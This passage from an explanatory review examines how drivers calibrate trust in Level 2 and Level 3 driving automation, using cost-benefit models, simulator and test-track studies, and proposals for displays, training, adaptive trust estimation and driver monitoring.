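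The published averages contain errors. For the four videos in which the car drove safely, the average wish to intervene was −2.06 with explanations, which is impossible on a scale that ends at −2. Average approval across all eight videos was 1.06 without explanations and 1.64 with them. If the wrong manoeuvres averaged −0.14 and 0.56, and each set of four videos counted equally, the safe manoeuvres would have to average 2.26 and 2.72, which are also off the scale. The turn into the wrong road scored 1.57, close to full approval, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that people did not approve of the car's mistakes.

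Even if the averages were correct, the study would give no good reason to believe either that drivers have automation bias or that they don't. Viewers did not know where the car was supposed to go, so a turn into the wrong road could look normal. They were not driving, and nobody rated the same manoeuvres performed by a human driver.

### A benchmark for looking away

In the simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers spent more of their looking time on a video when conditions felt safe. This difference alone does not show whether they watched the road the right amount in both conditions, too little in both, or too much in both. Deciding which is true requires a standard independent of the drivers' own behaviour.

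One such standard compares costs with benefits. Looking away pays when

λ × d × S < v

As in the earlier formula for expected harm, λ is the number of times per hour that the driver needs to intervene, and S is the severity of a miss, here in money. Looking away increases the chance of reacting too late by d, and v is the value of an hour of freed attention. We use the increase instead of the total chance because even an attentive driver sometimes reacts too late.

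Here is the calculation, with invented figures, for a motorway in heavy rain and for the same motorway when quiet and dry.

| | Heavy rain, dense traffic | Dry and quiet |
|---|---|---|
| System needs the driver | once in 20 hours | once in 1,000 hours |
| Added chance of reacting too late | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average harm from a miss | €100,000 | €500,000 |
| Cost of looking away, per hour | €2,500 | €250 |
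| Value of the freed attention, per hour | €25 | €25 |

Harm is greater on the quiet road because traffic moves faster there. Looking away is ten times as harmful in the rain, so drivers who watch more closely in rain are adjusting in the right direction. But the harm from looking away far outweighs the benefit on the dry road too. A driver who watches a video there and turns it off when the rain starts responds sensibly to the change in risk, but was paying too little attention to the road before.

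Whether looking away on the dry road is sensible depends on how often the system needs the driver. With the other figures unchanged, looking away breaks even if the system needs the driver once in 10,000 hours. If it needs the driver only once in 100,000 hours, looking away costs €2.50 an hour and is worth it. An experimenter could record the same glances whether the driver was making a serious mistake or a reasonable choice.

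The benchmark also depends on whose risk it includes. A driver who reads a message gets all the benefit, while other road users bear part of the risk. Drivers who consider only their own safety will therefore look away too readily, even if they estimate the benefits and risks correctly. This is one reason Level 2 rules require constant supervision instead of letting each driver decide when to look away.

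### How often a driver should look up

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can call monitoring complacent only if it falls below an optimal rate. A missed signal does not prove complacency, because someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a signal appears, even if they divide their attention perfectly. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to claim behaviour is complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

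A simplified model shows what an optimal rate might look like for a driver. Suppose a driver looks up n times an hour at regular intervals. After a failure begins, the driver has a time W in which reacting still prevents harm. If the looks are further apart than W, the chance of catching a failure is W × n. Each look costs c, the value of the attention it takes. Then

cost per hour = c × n + λ × S × (1 − W × n)

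Each extra look adds c to the cost and saves λ × S × W. If the saving is larger than c, the driver should add looks until they are no more than W apart. Further looks bring no benefit in the model. If the saving is smaller than c, the driver should not look up at all.

With the invented figures for the dry motorway and a W of three seconds, each look saves about 42 cents. A one-second look costs about 0.7 cents at €25 an hour, so looking is clearly worthwhile. In heavy rain each look saves about €4.20, but the best interval is still three seconds. This is because how often the system fails affects only whether looking is worthwhile, while the time available to react determines how often to look. Rain and fog can shorten that time by hiding hazards until the car is close, so drivers have a good reason to look up more often in those conditions.

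*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a similar result for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way of monitoring was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum, but became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent, their monitoring should have got worse. Drivers may still be complacent, but this result shows that poor detection of failures can have other causes.

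Both models simplify real driving, in which looks vary in length, hazards don't arrive at random, and constant checking is tiring. The main practical difficulty is that drivers need to know λ. If the system on the dry motorway fails once in 100,000 hours, a look saves only about 0.4 cents, and the best policy changes from looking up every three seconds to not looking at all.

### What trouble-free driving can prove

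Drivers can't learn a very low failure rate from their own experience. If a system fails λ times per hour on average, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is

e^(−λ × n)

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours drops to 5% when λ × n is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a driver can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n per hour.

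| Hours without a failure | Failure rates this rules out | Time needed at five hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 6 per hour | one drive |
| 100 | above 3 in 100 hours | 20 weeks |
| 1,000 | above 3 in 1,000 hours | nearly 4 years |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 hours | about 115 years |

In the hypothetical dry-motorway example, the benefit of looking away equals the expected harm when the system fails once every 10,000 hours. A single driver would therefore need more than a lifetime of trouble-free driving for that experience to justify looking away. After 20 trouble-free weeks, the driver may feel sure of the car, but the evidence is still compatible with a failure about every 34 hours.

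Drivers gather evidence about difficult conditions even more slowly. If only five of a driver's first 100 hours are in heavy rain, and the system doesn't fail during those five, the driver can rule out only rates above 0.6 failures per hour in rain. Apart from any greater danger, watching more closely in rain makes sense because the driver knows less about how the system performs there.

A manufacturer is in a much better position, because ten thousand cars driven five hours a week cover 30,000 hours in less than a week. The company must still be able to recognise the failures that drivers quietly correct, and a software update may change the failure rate. Drivers who know the results of such monitoring could have good grounds for relying on a system they have barely used, which their own experience alone would not give them.

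### The case that drivers calibrate well

An argument that drivers rely on assistance sensibly could rest on four claims: perceived risk tracks actual risk, systems fail in the same conditions that make drivers feel in danger, drivers watch more closely as perceived risk rises, and the lighter monitoring that remains on safe-seeming roads is enough to catch the rare failures there. If all four are true, drivers are directing their attention roughly where it does the most good.

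#### Perceived risk tracks actual risk

Drivers judge some kinds of danger well. In He and colleagues' motorway simulator study, drivers rated the danger higher when a merging car left a smaller gap or the vehicle ahead braked harder, both of which make a crash more likely. Drivers are worse at sensing how severe a rare crash would be. In Klingegård and Larsson's survey, most of the Swedish cruise control users were comfortable using it on country roads, and the earlier comparison of expected harm showed that a quiet motorway can be riskier than a city street that feels more dangerous.

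At Level 2 the actual risk also depends on how ready the driver is to step in, so drivers have to judge their own alertness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study that found drivers poor at this. On a simulated trip of about six kilometres, participants with automated driving rated their situation awareness higher than those driving by hand, but travelled farther before reacting to hazards. They did so both for hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

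George Nasser, who led the study, attributes the gap to drivers paying less attention as they hand over control and trust the car more. If so, automation makes drivers less alert without their noticing, and they feel safer even as their actual risk rises.

But slower reactions do not always mean poorer recognition. Someone driving by hand has to respond to an indicator light, while someone whose car is driving may see the light and wait to find out what the car does. Waiting could be reasonable if the car usually responds correctly. Downes's article, a university news item, does not give the automation level, the number of participants or the size of the delay, so it is hard to tell how much danger the delay added.

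#### Systems fail where the road feels dangerous

Rain, glare and dense traffic make drivers uneasy and also interfere with sensors. A driver who becomes more alert in these conditions will catch many failures without knowing how the system works.

Other failures come without such a cue. Nasser cites a fatal 2016 crash in the United States in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the car's path. The driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the system was active. The system's behaviour up to that point need not have worried the driver.

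Even if most failures come with a cue, the rest can do most of the harm. Suppose that 90 of every 100 failures happen in bad conditions, where alert drivers miss one in ten, and the other ten happen on calm roads, where relaxed drivers miss seven in ten. At the earlier invented costs of €100,000 per miss in bad conditions and €500,000 per miss on calm roads, the nine misses in bad conditions cost €900,000 and the seven on calm roads cost €3.5 million. Calm roads then account for about 80% of the harm, although only a tenth of the failures happen there.

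#### Drivers watch more when they feel in danger

There is better evidence that drivers watch the road more when risk is high. They did so in the high-risk drive of Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, and other simulator experiments found weaker effects in the same direction, though individuals varied widely.

Automation may also change how much risk people accept. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied this with a computer game in which students inflated a balloon. Each pump earned a little money but risked bursting the balloon, in which case the student earned nothing from it.

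When students pumped by hand, they averaged 17.0 pumps on the balloons that did not burst. When the computer did the pumping after the first press and students only decided when to stop, the average was 14.8. The researchers suggest that automation makes people more cautious by weakening their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects.

To test the explanation, they varied how much freedom 43 other students had in starting the inflation. As the computer took over more of the start, the students' ratings of control fell steadily from 5.1 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Risk-taking changed much less, averaging 21.7 pumps at the lowest level of automation and 20.5 at the highest. The condition with no automation did not differ significantly from the others.

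In a third experiment, a warning appeared when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning worked in 20%, 50% or 80% of rounds, and students knew the percentage. They averaged 32.5, 34.6 and 37.4 pumps respectively. Students took more risk when the warning was more reliable, although they had earlier taken less risk when the assistance took over more of the task.

Chen and Zhang attribute part of the effect of reliability to a stronger sense of agency, but a simpler explanation is that students used the information in the warning. Because it came at 45% to 55% of the balloon's capacity, a student who saw it at pump 20 could work out that the balloon would last until at least pump 36. Pumping further was sensible, and the number of burst balloons did not rise significantly. Likewise, a driver who relies more on a more reliable system is not necessarily biased.

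It is unclear how far the game applies to driving, because losing a balloon costs pennies and the students were not supervising a machine that could make mistakes on the road. Chen and Zhang also cite a driving-simulator study by Brandenburg and Skottke as evidence that a high level of automation can increase risk-taking. Still, the game suggests that two drivers who perceive the same risk could accept different amounts of it because one has more help from the car. If so, perceived risk alone would not predict how closely they watch.

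#### Light monitoring catches rare failures

The strongest evidence against this comes from test-track experiments at Volvo, which Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the drivers' reactions in more detail. The car steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly, but the researchers told drivers to supervise it throughout and intervene when necessary. The drivers therefore had the same role as in a Level 2 car, but with a much more reliable system.

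In a first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions. The researchers told them that the car could drive the whole route by itself, but asked them to supervise it and not to use their phones. While following another car for half an hour, all of them looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. The longest glance away lasted nearly 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when a stationary balloon car appeared in the lane, but in this experiment the car braked by itself.

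The researchers then gave 76 other drivers fuller instructions, including warnings that the car might not detect objects in the road. These drivers also got reminders if they looked away for long. After they had driven for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, the car ahead suddenly swerved, revealing a garbage bag or a balloon car about 60 metres away and leaving them roughly three seconds to react. They had also been able to glimpse the object from a bend about eight seconds earlier. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

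Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, and all 21 had their eyes on it. With a sample of this size, the true share for such drivers could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not.

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers with high trust crashed, and they were slower than the others at every step, from showing surprise to steering or braking. Some never touched the wheel. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go around the bag.

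Looking at a road hazard did not tell these drivers whether the car had detected it. Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its output is hard to check, and whether the car has detected a hazard is especially hard for a driver to check in time. When the car in the first experiment braked by itself, it did so two seconds before the collision. At 70 km/h, a driver who waited until then to see whether the car would brake would have about 39 metres left. After one second of reaction time, about 19 metres would remain, but stopping at a hard 8 m/s² takes about 24, so the driver would have to steer to avoid the collision.

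An earlier failure did not make drivers cautious enough either. For 16 of the 76 drivers, the car had drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before the bag appeared. Six did not steer back, and five later hit the bag. Their trust may have recovered in between, as trust did within a single drive in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues. They also may not have seen a steering error as evidence of how the car would respond to an object.

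These crashes look like errors of omission. The car did not respond to the obstacle, and the drivers relied on the car and did not respond either, although the obstacle was in front of them. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody faced the same obstacle while driving by hand, so some of the 21 might have crashed anyway. The drivers' explanations suggest that most would not have.

The setting probably inflated the figure. All the drivers worked for Volvo and may have trusted its cars more than most people do. They were on a test track with a safety driver in the back seat, and some reasoned that hitting the bag was not dangerous. They also rated their trust after the event, so the ratings could partly be explanations of what they had just done. Even a tenth of that share on public roads would matter to a driver who assumed that watching the road was enough.

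The experiment did not compare safe with dangerous conditions, so it can't show that drivers supervise worse when risk is low. But it shows that drivers who look attentive can miss failures on an easy road after a long trouble-free stretch. On present evidence, Level 2 drivers are right to watch more closely when danger rises, but many probably watch too little and wait too long to intervene when danger seems low.

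At Level 3, the car is supposed to tell the driver when it needs help, so λ in the benchmark covers only the failures that the car does not announce in time. If it announced 99 out of 100 failures in time, and the driver responded to every request, looking away on the hypothetical dry motorway would cost €2.50 an hour instead of €250, less than the €25 that the freed attention is worth. This depends on the car rarely failing without warning, which the manufacturer can measure across a fleet but a driver has to take on trust.

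## Displays, explanations and training that help drivers judge when to rely

Drivers can't learn from their own trips how often the system fails, and they often can't see whether it has detected a vehicle ahead. Researchers have tested displays, spoken messages and lessons that could supply some of this knowledge, mostly in simulators. Several of these measures raised drivers' trust without making them better at supervising the system, and some made them watch the road less.

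### Showing what the car can handle

He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether a display can help drivers of Level 2 cars anticipate traffic conflicts. They divided 48 drivers, half of them novices, among three displays in a University of Toronto simulator.

The basic display showed only whether cruise control and lane keeping were on. The second also showed what the cruise control could cope with. The system braked at no more than 0.3 g, about 3 m/s², so it could not always stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard. Ignoring any delay in reacting, the gap it needs is

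gap = (v² / 2) × (1/a − 1/b)

where v is the speed of both vehicles, a is the car's strongest braking and b is the braking of the vehicle ahead. At 97 km/h, the system needs about 31 metres if the vehicle ahead brakes at 0.4 g and about 61 metres if it brakes at 0.6 g. The cruise control kept a two-second gap, which is about 54 metres at that speed, so it could handle the first case but not the second.

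The display showed this as up to four green bars that seemed to lie on the road ahead. More bars meant that the system could handle harder braking. When it could not cope, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps sounded. The third display added a small map of the nearby vehicles involved in a developing conflict and their possible paths.

Each driver met eight situations that gave early clues. In one, a slow tractor forced a line of vehicles to brake one after another, and an alert driver could see this before the brake lights of the vehicle directly ahead came on. In half of the situations, the driver had to step in to avoid a crash. Drivers could do a word-matching task on a touchscreen whenever they liked. Three people watched the recordings and judged whether the driver had acted or prepared to act, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, before the danger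 became unmistakable.

The odds that drivers anticipated the danger were 2.6 times as high with the traffic map as with the basic display. With the ability display alone, the odds were just over a quarter of those with the basic display. None of the 16 drivers who had only the ability display took control or changed a setting early in any of their 128 situations. They also looked at the early clues later and for less time, and spent more time on the touchscreen once the clues had appeared. Yet their trust in the system was 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of drivers with the basic display, and they found the system more satisfying than either of the other groups did.

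The ability display improved safety: when drivers had to act, they kept a longer minimum gap with it than with the basic display, because the beeps prompted them to brake. The traffic map improved safety more. Drivers with the ability display seem to have relied on the car to detect danger, which worked because the car always issued a request when one was needed and its requests were always correct. In the Volvo test-track experiment, the car gave no warning of the bag in the road, so a driver who had learned to wait for beeps would have been badly prepared.

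The traffic map may have a similar weakness. It showed only vehicles that mattered to a conflict, so a vehicle's appearance on it could have worked as an early alarm. The simulator also gave the display perfect information, much of which a real car could get only through radio links to other vehicles and to the road. Four drives of about six minutes were too short to show whether people would start watching the map instead of the road. The map clearly improved the minimum gap only among experienced drivers.

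Experienced drivers also adjusted to risk in a way that novices did not, taking fewer long glances at the touchscreen in situations where they would have to step in than in situations the car could handle. A display may therefore help most when the driver already knows what the traffic it shows is likely to do.

### Telling drivers what to do

A spoken message takes less effort to use than a map, and it can include advice. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people drove a simulated car at the University of Michigan under three conditions. As in the fog experiment, the car had Level 2 functions but drivers also had a touchscreen task, so their role was closer to that of a Level 3 driver.

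In one drive the car gave no messages. In another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third it followed the announcement with either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| | No message | Announcement only | Announcement and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Time from the stopped vehicle's appearance to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
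| Distance from the stopped vehicle when changing lane | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third. Neither significantly changed when drivers took over compared with no message, but drivers waited longer to take over with advice than with the announcement alone.

The timing suggests that drivers were waiting for the advice before taking control. A stopped vehicle came into view about 14 seconds before the car would reach it, and the advice came about nine seconds later. Drivers took control an average of 0.9 seconds after that. With the announcement alone, which came at the same point in the approach, they took control an average of one second before hearing it.

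Drivers rated their awareness of the situation highest when they received advice, although they watched the road less than with no message. They may well have understood the situation better, because every message was correct. The researchers saw less road-watching as a gain because they wanted to free drivers for other work, such as surveillance from a military vehicle. At Level 2, the same change would mean that drivers supervised less while feeling better informed.

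### When the information is wrong

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied how drivers respond when a car's explanations contain mistakes. Thirty drivers used a simulated Level 3 car in which a small humanoid robot spoke for the system. Everything the robot said was accurate for half the drivers, while one in three pieces of information it gave the others was wrong.

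In the first drive, the robot explained what was happening and why. In the second, it said only what was happening, but drivers could ask for more. Drivers were free to refuse when the robot asked them to take over.

With full explanations, drivers complied with the requests about equally often whether the robot was accurate or not. With short messages, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied less often than those with the accurate one. The researchers concluded that explanations made it harder for drivers to match their trust to the robot's reliability.

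That conclusion rests on only nine refusals out of 240 requests. Compliance is also an odd sign of over-reliance here, since a driver who complies takes the wheel and stops relying on the car. The fixed order matters too, because drivers had already heard the robot make mistakes by the second drive. Drivers who did not ask for more also heard fewer false statements in the second drive, and nine of the 30 never asked.

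The clearer result is that drivers took over faster with the accurate robot, in 1.5 seconds on average against 2.5 seconds with the inaccurate one, however much the robot explained. The researchers think drivers with the inaccurate robot used the extra time to check its statements against the road. If so, the delay was partly sensible, though it left less time to deal with the hazard. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Drivers rated the accurate robot 5.7 out of 7 for accuracy and the inaccurate one 4.9, so many seem to have barely noticed that a third of its statements were false.

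Taylor and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings. In a target-recognition task, people performed best when a reliable automated assistant gave them more information, and worst when an unreliable one did. Another study found that openness reduced the effects of low reliability. In a third, extra spoken messages overloaded drivers and cancelled out the benefits of a reliable collision-avoidance system.

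A driver can learn from an explanation why the car is turning but still not know whether the turn is right. In Manger and colleagues' study of Tesla videos, viewers approved more of the wrong manoeuvres when an explanation accompanied them, though errors in the published averages weaken that evidence. Information about the system's uncertainty would be more useful to a driver supervising it. Taylor and colleagues cite work in which people trusted a system less when it displayed its uncertainty, as they should if they had been trusting it too much.

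### Adapting the message to the driver

A message that suits one driver can mislead another. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) put people through eight takeover requests in a Level 3 simulator, with false alarms or missed requests for some. They then used clustering to group drivers with similar measurements into "believers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". A reminder of the car's limits could be useful to a believer but might lead a disbeliever to switch off a system that works.

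An adaptive car would work in a loop:

1. It estimates the driver's trust from behaviour, such as glances at the road and how long the system stays on.
2. It works out how reliable the system is in the present conditions and how much harm a missed intervention would do.
3. It compares the two and decides whether the driver trusts it too much, too little or about right.
4. It warns, reassures or stays quiet, and then watches the driver again.

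In this example with invented numbers, the car initially assigns equal probability to the driver trusting it too much and trusting it about right. A four-second look at a phone is three times as common among drivers who trust the car too much. After one such look, the odds that the driver trusts it too much are three to one, a probability of 75%. After a second, they are nine to one, or 90%.

Whether the car should speak depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Say that a needless warning costs 1, in annoyance and lost credibility. Saying nothing to a driver who trusts the car too much costs 2 in heavy rain and 0.2 on a dry, quiet road. (The tenfold difference matches the earlier figures for looking away.) The car should warn when

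p × L > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the probability that the driver trusts it too much and L is the cost of saying nothing. In rain the car should warn once p exceeds 33%, and on the dry road once it exceeds 83%. Starting from 50%, it would warn the driver in rain before any look at the phone, but on the dry road only after the second look.

Estimating danger is the hard part for an adaptive system. If it judges danger as drivers do, by close vehicles and hard braking, it will warn them least on quiet motorways, where they already watch the road least and a rare failure does the most harm. To avoid copying drivers' misjudgement, it also needs to account for how severe a crash would be at the current speed and for the fleet's failure record.

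Several groups have built parts of this loop. Akash and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, studied a task outside driving, a reconnaissance mission with an automated adviser. They inferred trust from whether people followed the advice, and mental workload from how quickly people responded. They then used a model to set how much information to show. Workload matters because explanations take attention, and a person who is already busy may do worse when shown more information.

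Akash, Jain and Misu applied the same kind of model to Level 2 driving in 2020, according to *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021). The state that matters is hidden in such a model, so the computer keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. Sheng and colleagues used a similar method to plan a car's actions around a person's trust. In their simulator, people reported their trust continuously by pressing buttons on the steering wheel.

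In their work on Level 3 cars, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues estimate a driver's trust from eye tracking, time spent using the system, performance on a secondary task, and events such as false alarms. Their method predicts the driver's trust, compares this with the driver's behavior, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. Their context-adaptive trust management uses such an estimate to decide when the car should encourage a driver who trusts it too little or caution one who trusts it too much.

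#### Estimating a range instead of a number

These methods need good information about measurement errors, and one driver's trips provide little of it. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, therefore calculate ranges that must contain the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload as long as the errors stay within known limits. They build on their hybrid dynamic model of when drivers switch automation on and off.

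In a simplified example, a driver reports a trust of 0.60. The error in such reports is at most 0.10, so true trust lies between 0.50 and 0.70. The model predicts how trust will change over the next second and widens the range to between 0.49 and 0.71 to allow for prediction error. If this driver takes over only when trust is 0.60 or lower, a takeover lets the car narrow the range to between 0.49 and 0.60.

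Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method on 20 people who drove a simulated Level 3 car past construction zones. For most of them, the estimates were consistent with the data from the test part of the drive at least 75% of the time. The method was also better than a common probabilistic method at predicting whether the driver would be using the automation 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds later, and its advantage was clearer at the longer intervals.

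The method estimates drivers' trust, but the car did not act on those estimates. The researchers suggest that it could give drivers more time to take over when their trust exceeds the automation's reliability. The simulated automation never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether the car would have recognised a driver who trusted it too much after a failure. The method also depends on drivers occasionally rating their own feelings.

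#### Cars that hold a conversation

Language models would let a car ask the driver questions and respond to the answers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews what this would change at Level 3 and reports no new experiment. The main difficulty is that the car changes the driver's behaviour while interpreting it.

In Feng's example, a car nearing unfamiliar roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the road layout, or may only have done as asked. In the phone example, looking away was evidence of too much trust. But looking at the road when asked is not good evidence that the driver doesn't trust the car too much, so the car needs new probabilities for behaviour that follows a request.

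Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng at NC State studied prompts that ask drivers about the surrounding traffic during simulated Level 2 driving. According to AlphaGalileo's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, each prompt was a sound followed by a text question, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. Drivers have to look at the traffic to answer correctly, but reading the question takes their eyes off the road. Bai and Feng describe earlier findings on such prompts as few and inconsistent.

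Conversation with a car could also lead drivers to extend their trust from one of its abilities to another. If a car gives good restaurant advice in the same voice that announces lane changes, drivers might trust its steering more than they should. Feng presents this as a question to investigate. An experiment could vary the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, then observe which tasks people hand over to the car.

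### Teaching drivers before they set off

Most buyers of Level 2 cars learn to use the system by trial and error or from brochures and manuals, and only a minority get any instruction from a dealer. *Trust rises, attention falls* (Chouchane, Sakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a five-minute briefing would help. Fifty-five Japanese drivers who had never used a Level 2 system heard one of three briefings, took a short practice drive, and then supervised a simulated car for 15 minutes on an expressway at about 80 km/h. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the system to handle, and the system prompted the driver to take over.

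The first, basic briefing said only that the system could drive and that the driver must monitor it. The second explained how the cameras worked and why they worked less well in bad weather. The third presented the same facts as limits within which the system could operate. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points.

| Briefing | Trust before | After briefing | After practice drive | After main drive | Median takeover time |
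|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
| How the system works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Limits of the system | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in every group, and the choice of briefing made no significant difference to the increase. The practice drive raised trust more than any of the explanations did, although a few minutes without a problem is very little evidence about a system that may need the driver's help once in 200 hours.

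Drivers briefed on how the system works looked more at the car's own display and took over about 0.6 seconds faster than drivers briefed on its limits, a difference of some 14 metres at 80 km/h. They were not significantly faster than the group given the basic briefing, so it is unclear whether explaining how the system works helped or explaining its limits did harm. The published figures also list 21 takeover times for the limits group, which had only 20 members.

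None of the briefings changed how systematically drivers scanned the road in the 24 seconds around the moment another car cut in. Drivers whose trust rose more tended to report more mind-wandering, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.30). The test measured how fast drivers responded when the car asked for help, so it could not show whether they would have noticed a failure without an alarm.

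The limits group had the highest average score for mind-wandering, although the difference could be due to chance. Chouchane and colleagues suggest that these drivers were waiting for the conditions on their list, such as rain or missing lane lines, and relaxed when none appeared. The experiment did not test this explanation, but there is a real risk that a driver who learns that the system fails in fog will conclude that it works in all other conditions.

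Doctoral research at the University of Toronto used training that teaches people when and how to rely on a system instead of listing its limitations. No list can cover every situation in which a car may fail, and few drivers could remember a complete one. Drivers can follow a rule such as "if you would brake, brake" without knowing which sensor has failed. The drivers in the Volvo experiment who watched the bag and waited for the car to act had been warned that it might not detect objects, so they lacked a habit of acting themselves.

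*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites a study in which people trusted adaptive cruise control more after reading what it could and could not do. Knowing a system's limits may make the rest of its behaviour seem predictable. Higher trust is an improvement for drivers who were too wary.

#### Practising with failures

Drivers seem to learn more from experience than from being told, so training could give them experiences that are rare in ordinary driving. In a simulator, drivers can experience in the first ten minutes a failure that occurs once in 200 hours on a motorway. He, Kanaan and Donmez gave their drivers a practice drive that included a braking event the car could not handle. They cited earlier work in which drivers who had experienced takeovers calibrated their trust better than those who had only heard about them.

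The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* recommends introducing new users to varied situations, including unusual ones, either directly or through training, so they can make mistakes and learn from them safely. The 2024 review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* cites an experiment in which trained drivers reacted faster and had better-calibrated trust than untrained ones.

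Practice may help less on the road. Some drivers in the Volvo study hit the bag even after an earlier steering error, so a lesson from one kind of failure may fade or may not carry over to another. A driver who practises once and then commutes for a year without trouble sees the car cope far more often than fail. Repeating the practice, perhaps after each software update, would be reasonable, but these studies did not follow trained drivers for long enough to show how often they need it.

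### Secondary tasks that pause themselves

Another proposal is for the car to pause a film playing on its own screen when rain starts or roadworks approach. This gives the driver a clear signal to look up when there is most to see, without depending on the driver's judgement.

Pausing a video automatically when driving risk rises would mainly help drivers who don't adjust by themselves. Some drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment still spent nearly half their looking time on the video in the high-risk drive. The feature suits Level 3 cars, where drivers are allowed to watch videos. At Level 2 they should not be watching at all, and a feature that pauses the video in rain would give them the impression that watching is fine in sunshine.

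Pausing the film automatically has the same weakness as the Toronto beeps. Once drivers learn that the film stops when the road becomes dangerous, they take a film that keeps playing as a sign that all is well. But the car can pause the film only for dangers it recognises, and the worst failures are those it misses. It also has no control over a paperback or an unlinked phone. In Feng's example, the car instead asks the driver to pause the film. A request like this works with any activity, but the driver can ignore it. Feng cites a 2025 experiment that used a language model to try to persuade drivers to change what they were doing, and notes that researchers still have to show how such effects contribute to a safe takeover.

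### Rebuilding trust after a failure

Ebinger and colleagues worried that drivers who have just seen a system fail will not use it once it is working again. A message in the car could help by explaining what went wrong and whether the cause has passed, for instance that the lane lines had worn away for two kilometres and are now clear. The driver would then have reason to rely on the system again, and to expect the same failure the next time the lines are worn.

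A general apology or a reassuring tone would raise trust without giving any such reason. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which openness reduced the loss of trust from low reliability, which is good if the system has recovered but harmful if it is still unreliable. Feng similarly notes that conversation could make people willing to use a car again before its driving has improved. Feng proposes judging any attempt to repair trust by what drivers later hand over to the car and how closely they watch it.

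Drivers' need for help regaining trust after a failure differs by automation level. A Level 3 driver who keeps monitoring the system after it has recovered loses the main benefit of having it. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching anyway, and in Ebinger's experiment trust returned within minutes of the second lane departure without any help. After a failure in a Level 2 car, a message that helps the driver remember the failure, such as a reminder at the start of the next trip, would be more useful than one meant to restore trust.

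## Attention monitoring, operating limits and regulation

Drivers can ignore what they learn from displays and training. A car can also check whether the driver is watching the road, lock inattentive drivers out of the system, prevent the system from running on some roads, or change how much of the driving the system does. Regulators and rating bodies can demand these measures. Their benefit depends on whether they make drivers supervise the car or only appear to supervise it.

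### How cars check on the driver

The older method uses a torque sensor to measure the turning force on the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects none for a set time. Drivers can get a warning even with their hands resting on the wheel, and can prevent one by nudging it every few seconds. Touch sensors in the rim remove the need to nudge, but neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

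The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointed and how far the eyelids have closed, then classifies the driver, moment by moment, as looking at the road or away. A timer runs while the driver looks away and triggers a warning when it reaches a limit.

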